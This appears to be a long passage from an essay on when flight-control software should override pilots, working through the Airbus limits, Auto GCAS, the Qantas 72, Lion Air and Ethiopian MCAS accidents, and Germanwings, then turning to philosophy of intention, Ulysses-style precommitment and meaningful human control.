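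In the Airbus, pulling the stick fully back also worked better than the usual technique in older aircraft, raising the nose at 3 degrees per second. None of the US airlines flying the Airbus had adopted its full-back-stick procedure, because they did not think it prudent. Pilots trained on conventional aircraft learn that pulling that hard can stall or break the aircraft, and a hard limit helps in an emergency only if the pilot trusts it enough to pull fully back.

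Rogers accepts that this kind of technology might have prevented the crash of an American Airlines jet with conventional controls, which hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, as its crew tried to avoid it. According to calculations in the accident report, the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point where it first struck if the crew had held the best angle of attack perfectly.

The evaluation team nevertheless preferred soft limits. It called this a subjective judgement, based on the possibility of situations the designers had not foreseen. The flight tests could not show whether the preference was right, since the team had planned every manoeuvre. The team recommended combining the designs so that a pilot could get the maximum permitted performance by pulling fully back, and could press a switch to remove the limit.

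### What the load limit costs

The effect of the load limit can be estimated with the same simplified pull-up calculation as for Auto GCAS. The height lost in levelling out from a dive at angle θ is

v² (1 − cos θ) / ((n − 1)g)

where *n* is the load factor. For a 30-degree dive at 200 m/s:

| Load factor | What it represents | Height lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 g | The A320's software limit | 364 m |
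| 3.8 g | The strength US rules require before structural failure | 195 m |
| 4.9 g | Rogers's rough estimate for a lighter A320 | 140 m |

The rules require a 50 per cent margin above the 2.5 g limit, which gives the second row. Rogers gets the third by assuming that the structure can carry the same total force at any weight. On that assumption, an A320 that takes off at 169,750 pounds and burns fuel down to 130,000 pounds could withstand 169,750 × 2.5 × 1.5 / 130,000 ≈ 4.9 g. He concedes that no engineering analysis supports that figure, citing a conversation with a senior Airbus engineer.

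Even the 3.8 g pull-up saves 169 m, which is easily enough to make the difference between hitting the ground and missing it. A pilot with only 250 m of height left would crash in an intact aircraft at 2.5 g, but might survive in a damaged one at 3.8 g. If the pilot pulls harder for that reason, software that refuses the command defeats the pilot's intention to survive. The calculation assumes that the aircraft is flying fast enough to produce these loads and reaches them immediately, so it shows the size of the trade-off but doesn't predict what a particular airliner would do.

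### China Airlines 006

Rogers's real-world example is China Airlines flight 006, a Boeing 747SP that fell more than 30,000 feet over the Pacific on 19 February 1985. He lists it among the cases in which a recovery "needed or used" more than 2.5 g. The accident is good evidence that the recovery used more than 2.5 g, but not that it needed to.

The *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes how the aircraft's outer right engine lost power while it was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet. The uneven thrust pulled the aircraft to the right. The autopilot could not use the rudder, so it turned the control wheel to try to keep the wings level, until the wheel would turn no further. The captain, preoccupied with the engine and the falling airspeed, did not apply rudder. The aircraft rolled onto its back and dived into cloud,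 with its nose as much as 68 degrees below the horizon.

The crew believed their attitude instruments had failed. The captain pulled back without knowing which way up the aircraft was, and the flight recorder recorded peaks of 4.8 g and 5.1 g. He regained control after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet, and stabilised it at about 9,500. The forces had torn large pieces off the tail and permanently bent the wings upwards by two to three inches, but the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco. Two of the 274 people on board had serious injuries.

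The peaks came at 30,552 and 19,083 feet, well above the height at which the captain regained control. The second occurred during a pull-up that slowed the descent, but the aircraft then slowed to below 100 knots, under its stalling speed of about 155, so it was hardly under control. There was also plenty of height for a gentler recovery. Even from a 68-degree dive at 250 m/s, the formula above gives a height loss of about 2,700 m (8,700 feet) at 2.5 g, less than half the height remaining at the second peak.

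Hard limits might even have prevented the dive, since Rogers notes that Airbus's limits keep a pilot from stalling or over-banking. The accident does support his point that the structure has strength in reserve, because it shows that an airliner can survive about twice its design load. It also shows why designers are reluctant to let pilots use that reserve.

A simulated dive in a Boeing 727 is better evidence for soft limits. Rogers reports that the recovery peaked at 3.5 to 4 g, used more than 5,000 feet of height and ended less than 5,000 feet above the ground. By the same formula, limiting the load to 2.5 g would have increased the height lost by roughly 70 to 100 per cent, using up most or all of the remaining height.

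### US Airways 1549

On 15 January 2009, US Airways flight 1549 struck a flock of Canada geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, glided the A320 onto the Hudson River, and everyone on board survived.

Sullenberger meant to keep the aircraft at its best gliding speed, but flew slower for most of the descent. In the last 200 feet, the aircraft was 15 to 19 knots below the lowest speed that leaves a proper margin above a stall. Investigators attributed this partly to stress and workload. A low-speed warning would normally have sounded, but ground-proximity alerts take priority, and fifteen of those sounded between 300 feet and the water.

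The angle-of-attack protection was active from 150 feet until touchdown. Sullenberger pulled the stick steadily further back below 100 feet and had it against its stop in the last 50, trying to raise the nose and soften the impact. In an unprotected aircraft at that speed, pulling back that far could have caused a stall. Investigators concluded that the protections let him pull fully back without that risk. He wanted as much lift as possible, and the software let him command it without having to find the safe angle himself.

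The software also weakened his command when the aircraft was not about to stall. The angle of attack at touchdown was between 13 and 14 degrees, about 3.5 degrees below the permitted maximum. In the last seven seconds, the nose rose from 9.5 to 11 degrees and then sank back to 9.5, although he held the stick fully back for the last two seconds. In *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on a pilots' forum, a contributor quotes the investigators' performance study, which attributes the weaker response to a "phugoid damping" term in the software. A phugoid is a slow oscillation in which an aircraft repeatedly exchanges height for speed. The contributor asks why the software should damp a slow oscillation just before touchdown, when the aircraft has no time to oscillate.

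*Airbus SAS A320-214*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration, states that the protection "inhibited the flare", the raising of the nose just before landing. It is less clear how much difference this made. The investigators found that the aircraft provided the maximum performance available at the time for its weight and configuration, and attributed the hard touchdown to the low speed and the resulting high angle of attack. The protection would not have been active at the recommended speed.

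The flight therefore supports the US claim on stalling but not on damping. When the damping reduced the effect of Sullenberger's command, there was no sign that the command would have defeated his intention. Airbus also did not tell pilots in its training material that the software could weaken their inputs like this. A pilot can hardly have accepted a limit without knowing about it, so it is harder to treat the limit as part of what the pilot intended.

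### A pilot who means to crash

In the cases so far, the pilots and the designers wanted the same outcome and disagreed only about how to achieve it. But on 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 4U9525 deliberately crashed the aircraft.

The A320 was flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. According to *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016), by the BEA, the French accident investigation authority, the captain left the cockpit at 9:30:24, while the plane was cruising at 38,000 feet. Twenty-nine seconds later, the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, commanded the autopilot to descend to 100 feet. The engines went to idle a second after that, according to *Germanwings*, an online account of the accident. Lubitz kept the captain locked out, and the plane hit the French Alps at 9:41, killing all 150 people on board.

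The aircraft did not stall, bank too steeply or exceed its permitted load, so the envelope protections did not intervene. The software limits how the aircraft flies, and it allows a normal descent above a mountain just as it does above a runway.

Software could in principle compare a selected altitude with a terrain map and refuse any descent into the ground. In 1999, Airbus was considering something similar, an automatic response to terrain warnings, for its planned A3XX, which became the A380. The argument for it was that pilots must not be able to delay a recovery with 600 to 800 people aboard. Rogers objected that year, calling it "unconscionable" to take control because of a possibly false warning without letting the pilot override the recovery. Airliners had received terrain warnings while circling at high altitude, often because their radar had detected another aircraft below, and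 a sudden climb there could be catastrophic.

A pilot override answers Rogers's objection, but it would make the system useless against Lubitz, who could have used it. Cancelling an Auto GCAS recovery takes a hard push or a switch press, which screens out most confused pilots but would not stop one who means to crash. A system that pilots can override can therefore protect against error but not against malice.

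Removing pilots' ability to override the software would also affect those with a good reason to fly towards the ground where there is no runway. Sullenberger did this while the ground-proximity system sounded repeated alerts. Software that forced a climb would have raised the nose of an aircraft without engine power and used up the speed he needed. Designers could add an exception for when both engines have failed, but they would have to anticipate every such exception, and a malicious pilot could trigger some of them by shutting down the engines.

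Software could not easily detect malice from the selected altitude either. Newstalk ZB's *Pilot practised plane crash* reports that Lubitz had selected 100 feet several times on the flight to Barcelona, while alone in the cockpit. This had no noticeable effect because the aircraft was already descending to land. Software that refused only implausible altitudes might have rejected these selections, but Lubitz could have chosen a more plausible altitude that was still below the mountains.

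### Protecting people from an intention

If engineers had solved these problems and the A320 had refused to descend, the refusal would have saved 149 people from Lubitz, which would be an excellent reason to install such software. But it would not have carried out Lubitz's intention. He was trying to crash, and had no standing intention to land safely that his command would have defeated. The practice selections suggest that he had thought about crashing at least a few hours earlier.

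One could object that illness had distorted what the Germanwings co-pilot wanted. BEA's *Accident to the Airbus A320-211, registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings* records that he had a severe depressive episode in 2008 and 2009, and that his medical certificate would become invalid if he relapsed. He might have wanted the aircraft to stop him if he had been well, but that is what he would have intended in different circumstances. If it counts as his intention, designers could defend nearly any override by imagining a healthier or wiser pilot who would have agreed to it, and no evidence about the real pilot could prove them wrong.

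Refusing Lubitz's command would have carried out somebody else's intention. The captain and passengers wanted to reach Düsseldorf, and the airline had entrusted the aircraft to its crew for that purpose. The case for following the captain's intention is particularly strong, because Rogers's principle gives final authority to the pilot in command, and Lubitz was not that pilot. Yet the same software would also have refused the captain if the captain had wanted to crash, because its purpose would be to protect the people on board from whoever was at the controls.

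If a driver buys a breath-test lock for their car because they know they make bad decisions when drunk, the lock carries out their sober intention when it refuses to start the car. If a court orders the same lock for a driver who would rather drive drunk, it protects other people from that driver. The court may be right to order it, but it would be misleading to tell the driver that the lock is doing what they want.

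Software that carries out a pilot's intentions needs a different justification from software that overrides them. For the first kind, it makes sense to ask pilots when they would welcome an intervention, as the Auto GCAS team did. But Lubitz's agreement would have been irrelevant to whether software should stop him. The case for stopping him depends on how many people such software would save, how many it would kill by refusing a pilot like Sullenberger, and who has the right to accept that risk for the passengers.

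## What happened when software overrode pilots on false data?

On three airline flights between 2008 and 2019, false angle-of-attack readings led flight software to push the nose down while the pilots pulled back to raise it. Everyone on Qantas flight 72 survived, but Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

### How false readings passed the checks on Qantas 72

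On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth in clear weather. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, one of the aircraft's three air data units began sending brief false values, or spikes, and two minutes later the nose suddenly dropped. The unit was probably mislabelling its data, so that it sent the value of another measurement as the angle of attack.

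The A330 had defences against a bad sensor. Its flight computers checked the three angle-of-attack readings 25 times a second, and rejected a unit for the rest of the flight if its reading stayed too far from the middle one for more than a second. To control the aircraft, they used the average of the first two readings. The ATSB worked out how the false values got through:

1. A first spike made reading 1 differ sharply from the others. The computers stopped using current readings and held the last good value, 2.3 degrees, for 1.2 seconds.
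2. The spike ended in less than a second, so the computers did not reject the unit.
3. When the 1.2 seconds were up, the computers averaged the current readings 1 and 2. At that moment they neither compared them with reading 3 nor limited how far the result could jump.
4. A second spike, of 50.6 degrees, happened to be present. Its average with the true reading of 2.3 degrees was about 26 degrees.

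Averaging the spike with a true reading produced a false value low enough to leave the stall protection on. A value above 30 degrees would have switched it off.

The stall protection then moved the elevators 4 degrees nose-down. A second function, which counters a tendency of the nose to rise at high speed, added another 6 degrees. The computers normally limited how fast the angle-of-attack value could change, to keep spikes out, but this limit also slowed the value's return to the correct figure. The nose-down command lasted about 1.8 seconds, although the spike had lasted less than one second.

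Airbus had introduced the 1.2-second hold to fix an earlier problem with false data. On a test flight in December 1991, two sensors on the same side of an A340 were temporarily wrong, and the software rejected the third, which was right. The redesign fixed that fault but also allowed the later spikes through.

### What the Qantas crew could do

The captain pulled back on the stick immediately, but for about two seconds it had no effect. The drop threw almost everyone who wasn't strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, 12 people seriously. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain brought it back to its cruising height. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first, and during it the stick had no effect for about 2.8 seconds.

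Before the first pitch-down, the captain noticed that the speed and altitude on his display were fluctuating, and switched to flying by the standby instruments and the first officer's display. The flight computers were still using the faulty unit he had stopped relying on.

The crew could have prevented the first pitch-down only by switching off the air data part of that unit. No message or procedure called for this, and they had no reason to suspect that false readings could move the elevators. The ATSB concluded that nobody could reasonably have expected them to do it in the time available. Airbus then issued a procedure, and when the same fault occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched the unit off within 28 seconds and the aircraft did not pitch down. Airbus later redesigned the software so that, according to the ATSB, incorrect data from any one unit can no longer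 affect the calculation.

Airbus's safety assessment had listed almost exactly what happened, a pitch-down command that the crew could not counteract. But the analysts had found only one way for false readings to cause it, two units failing together, and they put the chance of that below one in a billion per flight hour. When the ATSB reported, Qantas 72 was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate was acceptable to regulators for a failure of this severity but about 36 times Airbus's own target, though a single event gives only a rough estimate.

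### How MCAS worked

The software in the two fatal accidents was the Boeing 737 MAX's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The MAX's engines are larger and mounted further forward than those of earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing designed MCAS to make the MAX handle like its predecessors when the nose was too high (Creedy, 2019, *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*).

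MCAS moved the stabiliser, the large horizontal surface of the tail that the elevators are hinged to. Pilots adjust, or "trim", the stabiliser with thumb switches so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the control column. MCAS operated only when the autopilot was off and the flaps were up. If the angle-of-attack reading was too high, MCAS trimmed the nose down for up to about nine seconds. A pilot could interrupt it with the thumb switches, but if the reading was still high five seconds after the pilot released them, MCAS started again.

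The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of the nose. Comparing their readings could have exposed a false one, but MCAS used only one sensor at a time.

Pulling back on the control column didn't stop MCAS. On earlier 737s, pulling back cut off any electric trim that was pushing the nose down. Boeing disabled this cut-off for MCAS because the system had to work in steep, nose-high manoeuvres, where the pilot would already be pulling. The designers had therefore deliberately built MCAS to keep running despite the strongest sign that a pilot wanted the nose up. The column still moved the elevators, but they are much smaller than the stabiliser, and the pilot had to pull harder each time the stabiliser moved to push the nose down.

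### Lion Air 610

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board (The Jakarta Post, 2019). *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), by the Indonesian accident investigators KNKT, traces the loss of control to a faulty angle-of-attack sensor, the only source of data for MCAS. The same sensor had caused similar problems on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew reported the defect incompletely and nobody fixed it.

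The pilots' manuals did not describe MCAS. The crew trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times without having been told that the aircraft had a system that could keep trimming it down.

Nine days after the accident, the US Federal Aviation Administration issued an emergency directive warning that a false angle-of-attack reading could cause repeated nose-down trim. It told pilots to respond by turning off the electric trim with two cut-out switches. The directive didn't name MCAS, although Boeing described the system to airlines a few days later. The pilots of the next flight to crash had therefore been told more than the Lion Air crew, but mainly how to respond to a malfunction.

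### Ethiopian 302

On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi. Shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack reading, which MCAS was using, jumped to 74.5 degrees, while the right one peaked at 15.3 degrees, according to the Ethiopian accident investigators' *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (EAIB, 2022).

The table follows the stabiliser on a scale from 0 units (fully nose-down) to 17 (fully nose-up), on which 4 is neutral.

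| Time after first activation | MCAS command | Stabiliser | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Nose down for 9 s | From 4.6 to 2.1 units | The captain pulled with about 90 pounds of force, then trimmed up to 2.3 |
| 22 s | Nose down for about 7 s | Back at 2.3 units after the captain's correction | The captain trimmed up for 9 s, then the crew cut off the electric trim |
| 43 s | Nose down | No movement | The cut-out switches were already off |
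| 3 min 21 s | Nose down for about 5 s | From 2.3 to 1.0 units | The crew had switched the electric trim back on |

The first activation moved the stabiliser 2.5 units, and the captain's first correction reversed only 0.2 units. Because MCAS could activate again after each correction, limiting the size of one activation did not limit the total movement. Two full activations without correction would have moved the stabiliser from its starting position to the end of its range.

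The first officer suggested using the cut-out switches, as the directive advised. They stopped the software from moving the stabiliser, but they also disabled the pilots' thumb switches and left the stabiliser well below neutral. The first officer tried to move it by hand, using a wheel in the cockpit, and reported that it was not working. The aircraft was flying at about 340 knots, its maximum operating speed, and at such speeds the air pressing on the tail makes the wheel very hard to turn. For two and a half minutes, the crew held the nose up with an average force of 94 pounds (about 420 newtons). The nose rose when both pilots pulled but sank when only one did.

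The crew then turned the electric trim back on and made two short nose-up inputs. Five seconds after the second, MCAS activated for the last time. The pilots pulled with at least 110 pounds of force, but the nose kept dropping, and the recorders stopped 23 seconds later. All 157 people on board died.

Less than a minute before MCAS last activated, the captain went through the warnings with the first officer and said "Left Alpha Vane", the name of the faulty sensor. It is unclear whether he connected the sensor with the trim. Even if he did, he could not make MCAS use the right-hand sensor instead.

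### A good rule and a false reading

Most pilots would accept the rule "lower the nose if a stall is near". The Airbus software could only apply the rule "lower the nose if the *measured* angle of attack indicates that a stall is near". The two rules require the same action when the measurement is right. On Qantas 72 the measurement was wrong, so the software followed its rule and lowered the nose when no stall was near, violating the rule the captain would have accepted.

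In the Warsaw landing accident, the sensors were accurate but the designers' rule was too narrow, so a better rule would have helped. On Qantas 72, even a perfect rule for avoiding stalls would have lowered the nose if it had relied on the same false value.

A bodyguard who mistakes a car backfiring for a gunshot and knocks his client to the ground is trying to do what the client hired him to do. We might excuse him, but he has not protected anyone. Similarly, the A330 arguably applied a policy its captain agreed with, but the captain wanted to stay in level flight without hurting anybody, and the override defeated that. Even when a person agrees with a policy, a particular override carries out their intention only if the condition that triggered it is true.

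False readings also undermine the usual reason for overriding a pilot. Auto GCAS takes over from a disoriented pilot because its data are a better guide to the ground's position than the pilot's senses. On Qantas 72, the captain had the better information, so the same reasoning favoured leaving him in control. Auto GCAS avoids some such cases by disabling itself when its data are doubtful. To do the same, the A330 would have had to detect that its data were doubtful, but its checks failed to do so. The original MCAS had no second reading to check against.

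### Whose intention did MCAS serve?

The argument's fourth premise requires that whoever installs the automation does so knowingly and is entitled to install it. Boeing knew that it was installing MCAS, and regulators had certified the aircraft. If the manufacturer and regulator together count as entitled, MCAS might satisfy much of the premise, even though the Lion Air pilots had never heard of the system.

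This seems too easy, because a person can delegate a task only if they know that something will perform it. A pilot who doesn't know that MCAS exists can't have delegated anything to it. The premise should also require that the person whose commands the machine overrides know beforehand that it can override them. An unconscious fighter pilot can meet this condition, having learned about Auto GCAS before the flight.

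The pilots had not delegated control to MCAS, so the intention behind it was primarily Boeing's. Boeing wanted the MAX to handle like earlier 737s, partly so that airlines could move their pilots to it with little retraining, which the airlines also wanted. The EAIB lists the Ethiopian captain's training on the differences between the older model and the MAX as a computer-based course. Pilots also benefit from an aircraft that handles predictably, so Boeing's aim was not opposed to theirs, but that does not mean they had adopted it. Boeing also pursued this aim partly by reducing how much pilots needed to learn about the new aircraft.

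When a driver stamps on the pedal, I think anti-lock brakes serve the driver's intention even if the driver has never heard of them. But that driver has delegated nothing; engineers guessed correctly what drivers want. When engineers guess wrong, a user who knows about the function has some chance of recognising the problem and stopping it. The Lion Air crew had to infer from the aircraft's behaviour that the software function existed.

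Few pilots could explain how the A330 averages sensor readings, and delegating control to the software can't require them to. But they should at least know that the software can act against their commands, roughly when it will do so, and how to stop it.

Pilots can know about a danger without agreeing to it. The Ethiopian crew had access to warnings about repeated nose-down trim, but those warnings described it as a fault to fight. The crew also couldn't decline MCAS alone at the start of the flight, because the cut-out switches that turned it off also disabled the pilots' own electric trim.

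### Were these only faults of engineering and disclosure?

A defender of the US claim can reply that none of this counts against overriding pilots in general. Airbus left a gap in its checks, while Boeing relied on one sensor and failed to tell pilots about MCAS. The manufacturers could correct these mistakes without abandoning automation that overrides pilots.

The investigations largely support this description. The Jakarta Post reports that Indonesian investigators blamed design errors in MCAS and a lack of information on how to deal with its failures. Africanews (2022) quotes Amdeye Ayalew, the head of the Ethiopian investigation, as blaming Boeing for not disclosing the problems with MCAS "early and attentively".

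Other parties gave the pilots and airlines a larger share of the blame. Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, notes that the Indonesian report listed nine contributing factors and that Boeing's part alone would not have caused the disaster. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its comments on the Ethiopian accident separately (NTSB, 2022) after the Ethiopian investigators left them out of their report. The board objected that the investigators had paid too little attention to human performance. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance played a greater role in the accident sequence than the design did.

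This dispute matters more for assigning responsibility than for assessing the US claim. Even if a better-prepared crew would have saved the aircraft, MCAS was pushing the nose down when the pilots wanted it up and no stall was near. The crew's mistakes would explain why they failed to overcome the override, but they would not mean that the override carried out the pilots' intention.

The reply successfully defends the US claim, which is only that such functions *can* carry out human intentions better. One faulty system does not refute that. The A330's record is also good. One accident in 28 million flight hours, in which nobody died, could well be acceptable if the protections prevented enough stalls.

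Blaming failures on bad engineering doesn't much help someone deciding whether to trust a new system. Before October 2008, the A330's software seemed properly engineered. Airbus had reviewed, simulated and tested it, and had identified the dangerous outcome in advance. The ATSB cites a 1998 report by the UK Health and Safety Commission, which advised engineers to assume that even programs of modest size contain design faults. If defenders of overrides blame every failure on bad engineering, they are claiming only that overrides serve people when they work properly. That is nearly true by definition, and it gives no indication of how often overrides will work properly.

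The two manufacturers' corrections also support the claim to different extents. Airbus improved the software's handling of the data but left its authority over the pilot unchanged. If the correction works, the stall protection will override pilots only when a stall really is near, as the US claim requires.

Boeing changed how MCAS uses sensor data and reduced the software's authority. After a worldwide grounding that lasted 20 months, according to Flightradar24, the 737 MAX returned to service with a new version of MCAS. Boeing states that the new version turns on only if both sensors agree, activates only once in response to a false angle of attack, and never trims further than the pilot can overcome with the column. The first change makes a false activation less likely. The other two limit its effect if one still happens, so that a pilot who keeps pulling can raise the nose. Boeing also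 undertook to revise its manuals and training so that pilots would know about the system. In the redesigned aircraft, the pilot's present command prevails whenever it conflicts with MCAS, so the redesign is better evidence for automation that pilots can overrule than for automation that takes control away from them.

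## Which of a person's conflicting intentions should the machine serve?

A pilot who intends to fly home starts a turn that would take the plane into a hill. The pilot also intends to make the turn, so software that blocks it serves one intention at the expense of the other. The US claim needs a reason to prefer the intention to get home. It isn't enough that this intention came first, because people are entitled to change their minds.

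### Plans, and when to reconsider them

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Michael Bratman asks why people form intentions about the future when they could wait and decide at the time. One reason is that people often lack time to deliberate when they have to act, so they do some of their thinking in advance. Another is that they need to coordinate. Someone who has settled on flying home on Sunday evening can arrange to see a friend that afternoon, and their spouse can plan to meet the flight.

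Plans do this by constraining later decisions. Bratman's traveller still has to decide how to reach the airport, and the plan rules out some options. An afternoon limousine would clash with seeing the friend, which leaves a cab or a bus. Similarly, a pilot's plan to land at base rules out turning into a hill, provided the pilot knows the hill is there.

Plans would be little use if people kept reconsidering them, so by default a person should leave a plan alone. They have to reconsider it if they discover that they can't carry it out, but not if they discover a further reason in its favour. Many discoveries lie in between, such as finding on arrival that theatre tickets cost more than expected. Reconsidering is then worthwhile only if the benefit of changing the plan would outweigh the time and disruption involved.

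People rarely work out whether to reconsider a plan, and mostly rely on habit. Bratman holds that if the habits are good ones, a person can reasonably stick to a plan they would have dropped if they had stopped to think. But he thinks that if it is *obvious* to them that they would do better to drop the plan, they must reconsider, unless they have a special reason to distrust their own judgement.

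### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

The philosopher Alfred Mele calls intentions for later *distal* and intentions for the present moment *proximal*. The plan to land at base is distal, and the intention to turn left now is proximal. In *The phenomenology of action*, Pacherie (2008) argues that the distal intention continues to guide the action after the proximal one takes over, by checking that each step succeeds and that the person isn't acting against their reasons for starting. According to her, theories of this kind have tended to assume that the distal intention's role ends at that point. The proximal intention fits the plan to the situation as the person perceives it. Pacherie adds a third level, *motor intentions*, which set the fine details of a movement, largely outside awareness.

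On this account, a standing intention is a distal intention that is still in force during the flight. But it can lead the pilot to correct a turn only through what the pilot perceives, and a pilot who can't see the hill sees no need for a correction. Auto GCAS then makes the correction that the pilot, acting on that intention, would have made with better information.

The levels of intention can conflict even in a person who sees everything. Pacherie describes an experiment in which Pisella, Arzi and Rossetti asked people to point at a green target. They were to follow the target if it jumped as they began to move, but stop if it changed colour, whether or not it also jumped. When it did both, people making movements within a window of about 200 to 290 milliseconds followed the target instead of stopping. Pacherie concludes that proximal intentions do not fully control motor ones.

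Not everyone agrees that the motor states are intentions. *Motor Intentions* argues that some of those Pacherie describes violate the constraints that intentions should meet. If such states aren't intentions, a machine that overrides a purely reflexive movement isn't overriding an intention, which makes the override easier to defend.

### Three pilots and a hill

Suppose a pilot descending through cloud to land at base turns left, towards a hill.

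An *unaware* pilot doesn't know about the hill, so nothing has prompted them to reconsider their plan to land at base. On Bratman's account, that plan is still fully in force, and the pilot turned in order to carry it out. In Pacherie's terms, the proximal intention to turn was meant to serve the distal intention to land, and fails to only because of where the hill is. The pilot sees no conflict between the two, and blocking the turn serves the purpose of both. An unconscious pilot also still intends to land at base, just as someone who plans to attend a wedding on Saturday still intends to go while asleep on Friday night.

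A *mistaken* pilot has a false belief that makes the command look right, for example that an upside-down aircraft is upright. Here too, the override usually serves the pilot's plan. But a false belief can also change the plan. A pilot who wrongly believes that the base has closed and turns towards another airfield has rationally given up landing at base, because they think it is impossible. Software that steered them back to base would enforce an intention they no longer have. It could still keep them from hitting the hill, because both plans involve arriving alive.

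A pilot who has *changed their mind* knows about the hill and has a new plan. They may intend to crash, or they may have lost their engine and picked out a field on the slope. Either way, their distal intention has changed, and they are turning to carry out the new one. Planning theory doesn't help to justify software that enforces the old plan, even if the pilot was unreasonable to drop it. Bratman's conditions describe when people *should* reconsider, and a pilot who reconsiders too readily still no longer has the old intention.

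### Ulysses and the Sirens

People sometimes arrange in advance for others to disobey them. In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses must sail past the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew plug their ears and tie him to the mast, and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. As SKEMA's *Ulysses Bound to His Mast* retells it, he begs, the crew tighten the ropes, and the ship sails safely past.

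The social theorist Jon Elster made the story a standard example of *precommitment*. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) examines the traditional view that precommitment is a decision made in a cool state to prevent later decisions in a heated one.

In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. A good answer is that the earlier order mentions the later one. Ulysses told them what he would say, when he would say it and how to respond, so they don't have to guess at his deeper wishes. The earlier order also expires once the ship is past the Sirens.

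Auto GCAS is less like Ulysses tied to the mast than it first seems. Ulysses overrules a desire that he foresees, whereas the ground avoidance system corrects for a fact that the pilot hasn't noticed. Reminding Ulysses that the Sirens kill sailors would not make him stop begging, because he already knows it. But the F-16 trainee who blacked out in a hard turn began to pull up after waking and seeing the ground.

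Ulysses's crew have to follow his earlier intention against his later one, and only his explicit order entitles them to do so. Auto GCAS normally doesn't have to choose between a pilot's conflicting intentions, so the pilot's ordinary wish to get home is enough to entitle it to act. But a designer who wants software to resist what an informed pilot now wants can't rely on the wish to get home, and would need something like Ulysses's order.

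It would also have to be the pilot's own order. Elster came to doubt that constitutions are a way for societies to bind themselves. In the preface to his book *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), which shares its title with Pelc's essay, he cites the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that political actors only ever try to bind other people. Elster thinks this is too stark but close to the truth, and points out that Ulysses also put wax in the rowers' ears. An air force that installs an override for its pilots also binds other people. That may be justified, but it isn't precommitment unless the pilots have adopted the arrangement as their own.

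### A commitment that nobody can stop

Ulysses's crew could still have untied him if the ship had started to sink. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined a commitment that no one could undo in a 1960 book (excerpted in Air Force Magazine as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*, 2014). For perhaps $10 billion, a country would bury a device that could destroy all human life and connect it to a computer with hundreds of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set off the device.

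Kahn described the machine to reject it. He granted that it would maximise the chance of deterring an attack, but objected that if deterrence failed, it would kill too many people and do so "too automatically", with no human making the final decision. A Hudson Institute paper lists six features that Kahn wanted in a deterrent, including that it should be inexorable and controllable. These two features conflict. If leaders can call off the retaliation, an attacker may hope that they will, and if they can't, nobody can correct a coding error or a false sensor reading.

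The machine's logic resembles a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, which Bratman discusses. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a while but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon you have no reason to drink. If you foresee this, it is hard to form the intention at all. Edward McClennen argues that a rational person would nevertheless form the intention and then drink, because people with that policy get the money. Bratman disagrees, because by the afternoon drinking would obviously be silly.

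For both the toxin drinker and the country with a Doomsday Machine, the benefit comes from being committed, and carrying out the commitment brings only harm. *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational* (Mintoff, 2022) distinguishes the two cases by proposing that it can be rational to follow through on a commitment if you expect your life to go better than if you had never made it. The toxin drinker meets this condition because he will be ill for a while but a million dollars richer. A country whose Doomsday Machine is about to go off does not, because without the machine it would have suffered a terrible attack but some of its people would have survived.

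The leaders who built the machine presumably intended to protect their country. The machine serves that intention only as long as it never goes off, so it can't be carrying out that intention when it goes off and overrides them.

### Ordering reasons from near to remote

Most conflicts between a person and a machine involve more than two intentions, some of which belong to other people. In *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019) propose sorting them on a scale that measures how closely a reason bears on what the machine does, in time and in level of detail. Simple intentions, such as braking or steering right, are closest to the action. Plans, such as driving home, are further away, and social norms and laws are further still. The scale is part of a theory that a controlled system has to respond to the relevant human reasons.

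They apply it to cars that can switch between human and automatic driving. In 2016, a Tesla driver using Autopilot died when his car hit a lorry crossing the road. The car was highly responsive to his near intentions and would have stopped if he had braked in time. But his intention to leave the driving to the car came into conflict with his intention to arrive safely. The car did not detect the lorry, and it had no way of recognising that he wasn't going to step in. With that ability, it could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane when he failed to respond to its warnings. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control.

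They illustrate how a designer might use the scale with two rules:

1. Respond to a nearer reason only if it does not conflict with a more remote one.
2. Of the reasons this allows, respond to the nearest.

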